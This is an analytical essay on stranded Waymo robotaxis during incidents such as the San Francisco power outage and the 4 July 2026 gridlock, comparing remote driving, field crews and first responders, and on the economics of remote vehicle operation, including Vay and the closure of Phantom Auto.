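TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to move a Waymo. One happened in August 2025 on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, California, where a fire had held up traffic. The highway patrol was turning vehicles around, but a Waymo employee said in a call that "our car is not able to turn around". The employee wanted officers to drive it away and find transport for the passenger. According to Blasting News, an officer drove the car to a parking lot about 30 minutes after the call, and Waymo's staff took over there.

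Remote driving would probably have worked well here. The car needed to make one slow turn on a road where police were already controlling traffic, and Tesla's 10 mph limit would have been fast enough. Waymo's 2 mph tool couldn't have made the turn. Advice could also have worked if the ADS had been able to accept a path back along the freeway. But there are good reasons to design an ADS to reject such paths in almost all cases, and an engineer might prefer to leave this rare manoeuvre to a person.

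#### The Austin shooting

The best-documented case happened early on 1 March 2026, during a mass shooting in Austin. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger tried to make a U-turn near the scene and stopped sideways across the street, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that an officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speakers and that the car then drove into a garage, but it did not make clear who was driving. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* later reported that the officer drove the car into the garage.

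The officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video. He followed Waymo's guide for emergency responders and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact the company. About 30 seconds later he got in. With Waymo's help, he then took nearly a minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had meanwhile looked for another route, and police say the delay had no serious consequences.

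A remote driver might have been slightly faster, because the car only had to move far enough to let the ambulance past. But the steps Tesla requires before a takeover could easily take as long as the officer did. The officer could also look around for people on foot, which is important near a shooting.

Remote driving would have had a clearer advantage if no officer had been nearby. It might also have helped if an operator had taken over as soon as the car got stuck, before the ambulance reached it, but the car would have had to detect almost immediately that it couldn't finish the turn.

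### Time, risk and cost

The three remedies differ in who takes the risk as well as in speed.

| Remedy | Time | Main risks | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Possibly a few minutes, if an operator is free and the connection is good; Tesla publishes no figures | The operator misses a person or object on the screen | The company |
| Field crew | Waymo promises a few minutes; some removals on 4 July 2026 took three to four hours | Workers on foot near traffic; a long wait with the car in the road | The company |
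| Police officer or firefighter | About a minute and a half in Austin once the officer arrived; about 30 minutes after the call in Redwood City | The responder is unavailable for other emergencies, and may be driving an unfamiliar car | The public |

An officer already beside the car can usually move it fastest, and waiting for anyone else makes no sense when an ambulance has a patient on board. It becomes a problem when a company relies on officers to do this. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, says responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising automated vehicles.

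Waymo replied that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars by hand, and that it did not want this to become the default. Both statements are believable. A fire chief would want a way to move a car blocking a hydrant, without wanting the city to routinely recover Waymo's cars.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025. It has also produced an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which GHSA describes as covering tow operators as well as police, firefighters and ambulance crews. The Austin officer's quick work suggests that training helps. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected at the hearing that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the job and was offering to train them to do it better.

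Moving a stranded vehicle by remote control can also cause crashes. Tesla has reported five collisions under remote control, with objects including a fence, a tree stump and a dumpster. They did little damage, but an officer or crew member in the driver's seat would have had a better chance of spotting the obstacles. However, a crew member who walks up to a car in a live traffic lane risks being hit, and on a fast road that risk may well be greater than the risk from remote driving.

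### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a remote assistant a request for confirmation. During the outage, the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo was still declining in January to say how many cars had stalled. At the March hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, instead writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang's description is probably more accurate,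 because one car could stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in six cities two months later.

People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. That is about 4% of the stoppages, so most of the cars must have moved on after an answer arrived or the ADS resolved the situation itself. First responders removed at least two of the 63. Carroll said that police had to help at four or more intersections, though in some cases this meant calling Waymo or a tow truck. Waymo's crew moved dozens of cars, and towing companies reported a surge in requests from Waymo.

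A few of the cars caused most of the harm. At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure.

Police and firefighters also struggled to reach the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The officer in Austin had Waymo's help while he took over the car. If an officer needs that help and nobody answers, a staff shortage at Waymo can slow all three remedies at once.

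#### Would remote driving have helped?

For the 1,600 stoppages as a whole, remote driving would have made the queue longer. Suppose advising a car takes 15 seconds and driving it clear takes three minutes. Advising every stopped car would take just under seven hours of work, or about six minutes for 70 people. Driving every car would take 80 hours, or a little over an hour for the same 70 people, even if they did nothing else. The ADS in these cars could still drive and mainly needed somebody to confirm that it could go.

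The case for remote driving is much stronger for the 63 cars that people retrieved by hand. At three minutes per car, four remote operators could have moved them all within an hour. If a field crew needs 30 minutes per car, including travel, it would take 32 crews to finish in the same time. Most of those crews would have little to do on a normal Saturday, so it makes little sense to keep them on standby for a rare power failure, but a company could train some of its remote staff to take control of the cars.

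This assumes that the network works. Lawler's *Frozen Waymos backed up San Francisco traffic during a widespread power outage* reported that wireless data was limited that night. Many requests still reached Waymo, but a connection that can carry a question and a short answer may be too slow or unreliable for steering. Some of the 63 cars would probably have failed the connection check that Tesla requires before an operator takes over. Stanford CIS considers a worse case, in which all wireless communication fails and the cars can't receive any remote help. Only people on the spot could then move them.

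Waymo has since tried to remove the need for help. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power failure, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This would address the 1,600 stoppages better than a larger remote staff, provided the cars judge the intersections correctly and receive the message before the network fails. It would help less with cars that stop for other reasons.

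### The Fourth of July

More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's waterfront fireworks on 4 July 2026 and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes, trapping shuttle buses behind them. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for the show. The city had planned for the traffic, and a geofence (a digital boundary that keeps the cars out of an area) was supposed to help manage it.

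ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that the cars were stranded in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo said some ran out of battery while idling in the congestion, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. A car with a flat battery has to be towed instead of driven away. But tow trucks couldn't get through the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

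Waymo credited its roadside team with clearing the cars. In a separate incident, an empty Waymo drove over a firework and caught fire. The fire department and other local authorities put out the fire and helped remove the car, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*.

Remote driving would have done little for most of these cars. A remote operator can't move a car with a flat battery and, like the ADS, can't drive through stationary traffic. Even a Waymo specialist who reached the car on foot would have had to wait in it. A crowd that size may also overload the mobile network, since thousands of people are sending videos of the fireworks at once.

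Remote driving could have made some difference earlier in the evening. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that the cars were already struggling with vehicles and pedestrians before the show began. A remote operator might have been able to pull a struggling car to the kerb while there was still room. The president of the firefighters' union, Sam Gebler, told KQED that Waymos sometimes travel in a line, and that the ones behind become "paperweights" if the first one can't handle the situation. An operator could then free several cars by moving only one. But driving through a dense crowd in the dark would be especially risky with a delayed video picture.

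Flat batteries look easier to prevent. If a waiting car's computers, sensors and air conditioning use 4 kW, it would use 16 kWh in four hours, less than a fifth of the roughly 90 kWh battery in Waymo's Jaguars. A car that went flat therefore probably arrived with little charge, unless it was using far more power than this. Waymo could require a minimum charge for any car that goes near a large event. It could also place crews and portable chargers inside the area before the roads fill up.

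### What cities and regulators are asking for

Lurie has little authority over the cars because the state regulates them. In his July letter, he asked California to require companies to keep disabled vehicles from blocking traffic lanes, change their routes and service during an emergency, and share live data with cities. He also wanted companies to show in tests that their vehicles can handle large events. Waymo said it had successfully served other large events, including the NBA All-Star weekend and World Cup matches.

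California has passed a law, AB 1777, on how companies deal with emergency responders, including requests to keep cars out of a particular area. Machine Herald (2026), a website with AI-written articles, cites TechCrunch for a requirement to respond within 30 seconds from July 2026. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but a stranded car could still wait half an hour to be moved if the nearest crew is that far away.

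Texas is introducing rules that require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, after robotaxis there blocked responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Proposed federal standards are also meant to stop robotaxis from blocking responders, but Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) cautions that they would do so "on paper".

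A limit on how long a stopped car may block a lane would be more useful than a rule about how the car must be moved. Tesla could meet the limit with remote control, Waymo with more crews, and Zoox with field staff who steer from nearby. The limit would need an exception for traffic that nobody can get through, but not for a car that has run out of charge. Companies would also have to report their clearance times, which Waymo declined to give San Francisco for the December power failure.

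## What remote labour costs, and why Phantom Auto closed

Extra crews and remote operators clear the road faster, but a company has to pay them on quiet days too. Whether it can afford them depends on how much of their time each trip uses and how much money the trip brings in. Waymo publishes enough data to estimate the time, but Vay doesn't, so comparing the two requires assumptions about Vay. Phantom Auto, a California company that sold remote driving to other businesses, spent seven years looking for a market that would support it and closed in 2024.

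### Minutes of labour per trip

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provided just over 400,000 rides a week:

11,760 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 rides = about 1.8 minutes per ride

This counts all the time agents are on duty, including time spent waiting for requests and the Event Response Team's work after crashes. The time agents spend giving advice must be lower.

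Waymo employs more than 70 agents to keep 70 at work day and night, because each works only part of the day. May Mobility told Senator Markey in a letter that its assistants work 6 hours and 55 minutes of each shift after breaks. If Waymo's agents worked the same hours five days a week, it would need about 340 of them.

Waymo doesn't publish its remote assistance agents' pay. If an hour of an agent's time costs $30, including overheads, remote assistance costs about 88 cents per ride. About half the agents are in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through vendor partners. If their time costs $10 an hour and the other agents' time still costs $30, the average falls to 59 cents per ride. Moving all the work to the United States would add about $6 million a year, or 29 cents per ride. Waymo may have other reasons to use overseas staff, such as covering night-time hours in the United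 States, but on these assumptions its service doesn't depend on cheap foreign labour.

A Vay rental uses much more remote labour. Suppose the remote driver takes 10 minutes to deliver the car and 10 to collect it. At the same $30 an hour, those 20 minutes cost $10.

| | Waymo ride | Vay rental |
|---|---|---|
| Remote labour | 1.8 minutes, from published figures | 20 minutes, assumed |
| Cost at $30 an hour | $0.88 | $10 |
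| Waiting time | Included | Not included |
| Remote labour per hour of customer use | About 5 minutes, if a ride lasts 20 minutes | 10 minutes, if a rental lasts two hours |
| Who drives the paid journey | The ADS | The customer |

Vay uses about 11 times as much remote labour as Waymo per transaction and about twice as much per hour of customer use. On a six-hour rental, it would use less per hour than Waymo. But a Vay customer's hours include time when the car is parked outside a shop, which brings in only 10 cents a minute.

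Long rentals therefore matter a great deal to Vay. A customer who has the car delivered, drives 10 miles in 30 minutes and leaves it parked for another 90 minutes pays about $26.50 at Vay's current prices. That leaves about $16.50 after the remote driver's $10 labour cost. The 15-minute trip from the university to Chinatown brings in less than $11 with delivery, so the same labour cost would leave less than a dollar for the car, electricity, insurance and other expenses.

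The driver's other time makes even the longer rental look less profitable. If connecting to the car takes 3 minutes before each leg and drivers are busy for only 70% of their shift, the labour comes to about 37 minutes and $18.60. Vay can reduce this cost by persuading customers to collect or park the car themselves, which explains why its refund offer covers only rentals without a remote driver.

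### What the comparison leaves out

Vay gets its most valuable labour free because the customer drives the paid journey, whereas Waymo has to provide the driving with an expensive ADS. Vay also avoids the research costs of Level 4 automation, as Sacra's *Vay*, a profile for investors, notes.

Vay's chief executive has put the cost of a robotaxi at roughly $150,000. He is a competitor, so his figure is best read as a rough guide. Waymo's cars each provide about 19 rides a day. Over five years at that rate, $150,000 comes to about $4.30 per ride, nearly five times the assumed cost of remote assistance.

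Research could cost far more than either. If a company with Waymo's February traffic spent $1 billion a year on developing its ADS, that would cost $48 per ride, or $4.80 with ten times as many rides. Waymo's low remote labour cost is therefore good evidence that advice is affordable, but not that the whole business makes money.

Remote assistants are also only part of Waymo's wage bill. Waymo told Markey that they are a relatively small share of the staff who support the fleet. The rest include mechanics, electricians, depot staff, security guards and the field crews who retrieve stranded cars. Vay also needs people to clean, charge and repair its cars, so an exact comparison would have to include both companies' depot labour.

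### Why larger fleets need fewer spare operators

A small fleet needs more spare remote staff in proportion to its size than a large one, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive independently, the standard deviation of the number of operators needed at once is roughly the square root of the average. A company that needs 4 operators on average might keep 8 on duty, two standard deviations above the average, and half of them would normally be idle. By the same rule, a company that needs 64 on average could keep 80 on duty, and a fifth would normally be idle.

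This favours large companies under both models. It also makes outside suppliers useful, since they can share one group of operators among several small customers. The saving disappears when everyone needs help at once, as happened during San Francisco's power failure.

### Phantom Auto's start on public roads

Phantom Auto's plan relied on this kind of sharing. Shai Magzimof and Elliot Katz founded the company in 2017. At first they wanted to provide backup drivers for robotaxis, who would take over from a distant office when a car's software couldn't handle road construction or bad weather.

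Phantom gave its first public demonstrations in Las Vegas during the CES trade show in January 2018. A remote operator in Mountain View, California, steered a Lincoln MKZ through city streets with a Fortune journalist on board. Korosec (2018) reported in *Why Self-Driving Car Companies Are Eyeing This Remote Driving Startup* that Phantom sent data over several mobile networks at once and mapped their signal strength in advance. If every connection failed, the car would stop and turn on its hazard lights. Vay later took a very similar approach in Las Vegas.

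Katz presented remote driving mainly as an addition to the path suggestions that Waymo and Cruise already used, for when a car wouldn't move. Tesla makes essentially the same argument today for last-resort remote control. Katz also thought remote driving could replace path suggestions altogether. Phantom didn't claim that its operators could take over in a split second to prevent a crash.

By June 2018 the company had already announced deals with the public transport operator Transdev, the Swedish vehicle company Einride and the car maker National Electric Vehicle Sweden. Korosec's sources said Uber and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi were also in talks with it. An Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg that March, and companies were looking for more safety measures.

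But regulation didn't create a market for Phantom. In April 2018 California began to allow tests without a safety driver, as long as someone monitored the car and could communicate with it remotely. That person didn't have to be able to drive the car remotely, so a developer could meet the rule by having its own staff suggest paths to the car.

The larger problem was that hardly any robotaxis were running without a person on board, and a car with a safety driver doesn't need a remote driver as well. In April 2019 Katz said Phantom had talked to all the major developers about their real schedules, and that their claims of imminent deployment were "completely false". Phantom still had agreements with large car makers, but these would bring in little money until driverless cars were deployed.

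### From robotaxis to forklifts

Phantom turned to a new market, vehicles already in commercial use. For four days in February 2019, its employee Ben Shukman sat in California and drove a yard truck that moved trailers around a warehouse lot in Atlanta, 2,500 miles away. Insurance Journal's *Driving in Georgia While Sitting in California; Remote Control Beats Autonomy* (2019) described the advantages of yard trucks and forklifts, which move slowly, carry no passengers and can stay off public roads.

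According to Shukman, truck drivers who watched him said they couldn't have done some of his manoeuvres. He had first been inside a yard truck only three months before the article appeared, so the equipment was evidently usable. The demonstration didn't show whether he could move as many trailers in a shift as a driver on site, which a warehouse manager would need to know.

Katz hoped that drivers working from one place could serve retailers with dozens of distribution centres, switching between Alabama, Ohio and Oregon as needed. The delivery company Postmates also planned to use Phantom's technology in more than 100 sidewalk robots from 2020, according to *Nimble tech firms must adapt as promised self-driving revolution hits speed bumps* (Sage, 2019). Katz still saw robotaxis as the big opportunity, but the company needed revenue in the meantime.

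Forklifts became Phantom Auto's main business. The French logistics company Geodis worked with Phantom and the manufacturer Fenwick-Linde on a remotely operated forklift, and they completed the first successful tests in France in early 2021. Forkliftaction's *Phantom Auto halts operations* (2024) also describes an agreement in May 2021 with Mitsubishi Logisnext Americas, another forklift maker. Kenco, an American logistics company, began a pilot in its innovation laboratory the same year.

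Phantom Auto announced its largest orders in January 2022. Two logistics companies, ArcBest and NFI, agreed to deploy "thousands" of its forklifts over the coming years and led a $42 million investment in the company. Phantom Auto argued in the announcement that warehouses couldn't find enough drivers, with annual turnover often above 90%, and that remote work would let them hire people who lived far away.

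ArcBest supplied $25 million of the money. It also named its chief innovation officer, Michael Newcity, to Phantom's board (ArcBest, 2022). ArcBest was now Phantom's customer, lead investor and technical partner.

| Date | Funding | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $13.5 million, led by Bessemer Venture Partners | About $19 million |
| January 2022 | $42 million, led by ArcBest and NFI | $64 million, according to PitchBook |
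| April 2023 | $25 million | About $95 million by the time it closed |

The totals don't match exactly, probably because Phantom also raised smaller sums. FreightWaves' *ArcBest invests $25M in remote vehicle operation tech company* gives the 2022 total. ABI Research's *Autonomous Yard Trucks Are Attracting Strong Investment* names InfraBridge as the 2023 investor and says the money was meant to help develop driverless yard trucks.

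In 2022 Phantom also bought Voysys, a Swedish company whose video software was meant to reduce delay and keep the picture stable on poor networks. Time magazine listed Phantom's platform among that year's best inventions. Phantom closed in March 2024, less than a year after its last announced investment.

### Why Phantom Auto closed

Magzimof blamed "market conditions and insufficient funding" among other factors, according to CTech's *Remote driving startup Phantom Auto announces closure, lays off over 100 employees*. Inside Logistics' *Phantom Auto shutting down* quotes Katz as saying "We failed" in the mission to let anyone operate any moving machine from anywhere.

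The best evidence for the immediate cause is ArcBest's financial filing, *1Q24 Form 10 Q* (2024), which reports that Phantom was short of cash and had failed to raise more from investors or lenders. ArcBest had raised the value of its $25 million stake to $28.7 million after the 2023 investment, but then wrote off all of it. Companies have strong legal reasons to be accurate in such filings, and this account agrees with Magzimof's.

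Nico, in *Drive from Home*, a newsletter about start-ups, adds that another investment was almost complete when it fell through. This is plausible, but Nico doesn't give a source. In the same article, Nico writes that Vay's drivers work from home, when they actually work in a central office, so the article isn't strong evidence on its own.

A lack of money explains when Phantom closed, but not why investors stopped funding the company. Investment in automated driving had been falling since 2021, according to Nico, which would have hurt both good and bad companies. Still, Phantom had well-known customers and, on paper, a large order book. Investors may have seen that the orders were turning into revenue too slowly. Reports of Phantom's work with Geodis and Kenco describe tests and a pilot, and the thousands of forklifts promised in 2022 were to arrive over several years. Phantom's revenue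 isn't public, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

In early 2024 ArcBest launched Vaux Smart Autonomy, a system of forklifts and reach trucks that can drive themselves. One ArcBest centre monitors many of them and takes control when they need help. In April, chief executive Judy McReynolds told investors that ArcBest's pilot programmes with customers now used its own technology for remote operation, "instead of the Phantom Auto solution we previously used", according to Transport Topics' *ArcBest Reports $1 Billion Revenue for Q1* (2024).

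She didn't say whether ArcBest switched before or after it learned that Phantom was closing. FreightWaves' *Change in freight mix continues to weigh on ArcBest's volumes* says Vaux filled a void left by Phantom, which suggests that the closure came first. But a self-driving forklift takes more than a few weeks to develop, so ArcBest must have been working on the automation while Phantom was still in business, even if it replaced the remote driving software at the last minute. A new investor would have had to ask how much remote driving Phantom's biggest backer would need in a few years.

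#### The arithmetic of a remote forklift

The forklift business may also have saved its customers too little. Suppose a driver on site costs $25 an hour and a remote driver in a cheaper region costs $20. If the remote driver works 15% more slowly, the same work costs $20 ÷ 0.85, or about $23.50. The warehouse saves about $1.50 an hour, and it has to pay for the cameras, the network and Phantom's software from that.

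Sharing drivers would improve this a lot. If each forklift is needed only half the time, one remote driver could cover two in different warehouses, at about $11.75 an hour per forklift. Phantom's ability to switch a driver between sites was therefore the most valuable part of its service. But a manager can also give an idle on-site driver other work, and a busy warehouse may keep every forklift moving all day.

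Automation cuts labour costs much more than remote driving does. If one person can look after eight self-driving forklifts, labour falls to $2.50 an hour per forklift. The warehouse could then spend up to about $22.50 an hour on automating each forklift and still pay no more than it would with a driver on site. All these prices are assumptions, but the large difference explains why a logistics company might start with remote driving and end up wanting automation with occasional remote help.

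ArcBest continued in that direction in 2026, when it wrote off part of its Vaux business and concentrated the rest on autonomous products, according to FreightWaves' *ArcBest announces layoffs, closing 10 LTL terminals*. It still offers remote operation for complex or unexpected situations, according to its current product page, *Vaux Smart Autonomy*. Phantom's customer kept remote driving, but as a feature of an autonomous machine, which is a much smaller product to sell.

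Phantom most likely ran out of money because its markets developed too slowly to support about 100 employees and because the growing appeal of automation made investors unwilling to wait. A good demonstration and a famous partner were not enough to make it a viable business, but its failure doesn't show that the technology was unsafe or didn't work.

### Other suppliers

Scotty Labs, which made remote driving technology, had a similar problem earlier. It raised $6 million in a round led by a Google venture fund, then lost its main customer, Voyage, which ran self-driving cars in closed residential communities. The delivery company DoorDash bought Scotty Labs in August 2019. Sage's sources attributed the sale to the loss of Voyage and difficulty raising funds.

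Vay is now the largest of the companies that deliver cars by remote driving. According to Sacra's profile, from about the end of 2025, its competitors Halo, Imperium Drive and Sway Mobility had fewer than 50 cars in Las Vegas, four in Milton Keynes, England, and one in Detroit, respectively. These fleets may have changed since, and some of the pilot programs may have ended.

| Company | Remote help it sells or uses | Change of course or latest position |
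|---|---|---|
| Vay | Direct control | Still delivers rental cars; now also sells its technology and drivers' services |
| Halo | Direct control | A small rental service similar to Vay's |
| Imperium Drive | Direct control | Still used safety drivers to deliver cars, but collected them remotely |
| Fernride | Simple commands, with direct control in reserve | Moved from constant remote driving to mostly autonomous yard tractors; bought by Quantum Systems, according to an unofficial profile |
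| ArcBest | Direct control when its autonomous forklifts need help | Replaced Phantom's software with its own |
| Scotty Labs | Direct control | Sold to DoorDash in 2019 |
| Phantom Auto | Direct control, later with remote assistance and supervision | Closed in 2024 |

Ottopia and DriveU.auto, two Israeli companies, supply technology for other companies' vehicles and don't run fleets. Ottopia's software supports both remote driving and guidance to an ADS. DriveU.auto concentrates on the video and data link, which is useful for both, so it has less to lose if a customer switches from remote driving to guidance.

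Tools that only let an operator advise the vehicle are harder to sell separately because they have to work closely with the ADS. An outside supplier can show an operator video, but it needs access to the path-planning software to offer a choice of paths. Aurora and Zoox use their own tools, and May Mobility describes its remote assistance software as proprietary. When robotaxis arrived in large numbers, the biggest fleet did not need the kind of product Phantom had first set out to sell.

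Vay began selling its technology to other fleets in September 2024. Sacra lists car makers, trucking companies, delivery operators and car-sharing services as Vay's target customers. Besides its work for Kodiak and the Belgian company Poppy, Vay has tested remote parking and delivery with a Peugeot E-3008. Sacra expects Vay to earn higher profit margins from licensing than from renting out cars, because licensing customers buy the vehicles.

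That is reasonable, but it brings Vay closer to Phantom's position. A licence customer can cancel, bring the work in-house or automate it. Vay's own rental service is some protection, because it gives the company one user that won't leave and a place to show that the system works.

### Remote driving as a lasting business

Remote driving can be profitable on its own when a vehicle needs a remote driver for only a small part of the time it earns money. Vay's remote drivers deliver and collect its cars, and customers drive them in between. In mines, a remote operator controls the bucket and software does the hauling. In both cases, one operator serves several machines.

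A taxi with a remote driver for the whole journey doesn't meet the condition. A 20-minute ride with 10 minutes of empty driving beforehand would cost $15 in labour at $30 an hour. An ordinary taxi needs the same half-hour of driving, so the remote company saves only the time its drivers would otherwise spend waiting, plus any difference in wages. On the earlier assumptions, Waymo's assistance and vehicle would cost about $5.20 for the same ride, excluding research.

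Hiring remote drivers abroad at lower wages could reduce costs, but the law limits this. If Vay's drivers cost $10 an hour instead of $30, it would save nearly $7 on a rental with 20 minutes of remote driving. But Germany requires the driver to be in Germany, and the Law Commission wants Britain to prohibit remote driving from abroad for now. These restrictions on remote drivers do not cover Waymo's overseas agents, who give advice, but cheaper labour also saves the least per ride on advice.

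Vay's investors evidently think its business can grow. According to Sacra, Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, invested $60 million in November 2025 and may invest up to $350 million more if consumer revenue reaches certain milestones. So most of Grab's possible investment depends on results Vay hasn't yet achieved. Vay had raised about $192 million in total by November 2025.

Vay's revenue so far must be small by comparison. X107.5 reports more than 60,000 rides, which would have brought in about $1.5 million since January 2024 at an assumed average of $25 each. The model could still be profitable, because much of Vay's spending has gone on development that it won't have to repeat for every new city. But growth in rides alone doesn't prove that it will be, especially if the short trips lose money.

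### Remote driving as a bridge to automation

The other view, reflected in the plans of Coco, Fernride and Vay, is that remote driving is useful because it earns money and collects data until the software is good enough to drive the vehicles.

These companies own the vehicles or the driving software, so they benefit when each machine needs less remote driving. A supplier that charges for remote driving loses business when that happens. Better automation would have reduced the need for remote drivers among Phantom's customers, and slow progress in robotaxis had already taken away its first market.

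The business case for remote driving as a stopgap also depends on when full automation arrives. If it arrives soon, a company may never recover what it spent on driving stations and remote drivers. If it takes decades, the remote driving service has to be profitable without it, and is then hardly a stopgap. The best case is in between, with several years of useful service while software steadily takes over the easy parts of the driving.

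Waymo instead used safety drivers in its cars during development and never relied on remote driving. This required far more money than Phantom or Vay ever had. For a company without Alphabet's resources, remote driving may be the only affordable way to get empty vehicles onto the road early, even if the company eventually wants to automate them.

### Figures that would decide between them

Vay could settle much of the argument by publishing its average revenue per rental and the remote driver's paid minutes per rental, including time spent connecting and waiting. It should report rentals with delivery separately from those where the customer collects and parks the car. Remote driving is a business in itself if the delivered rentals cover their labour, vehicle and insurance costs. If only the customer-collected rentals do, Vay is a car-sharing company that offers delivery at a loss.

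The trend in remote driving minutes per rental would test the bridge argument. If they fell from, say, 20 to 5 over three years because software had taken over the quiet streets, that would be strong evidence that remote driving was helping Vay towards automation. If they stayed at 20 while Vay made a profit, automation would be optional. For the technology business, the useful measures are the hours of remote driving customers buy per vehicle and contract renewals.

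Waymo's most useful figure is the number of rides it provides for each hour an agent is on duty, which was about 34 in February 2026. The company already announces its weekly rides, so it would only have to publish an updated number of agents to show whether its software needs less help as the fleet grows.
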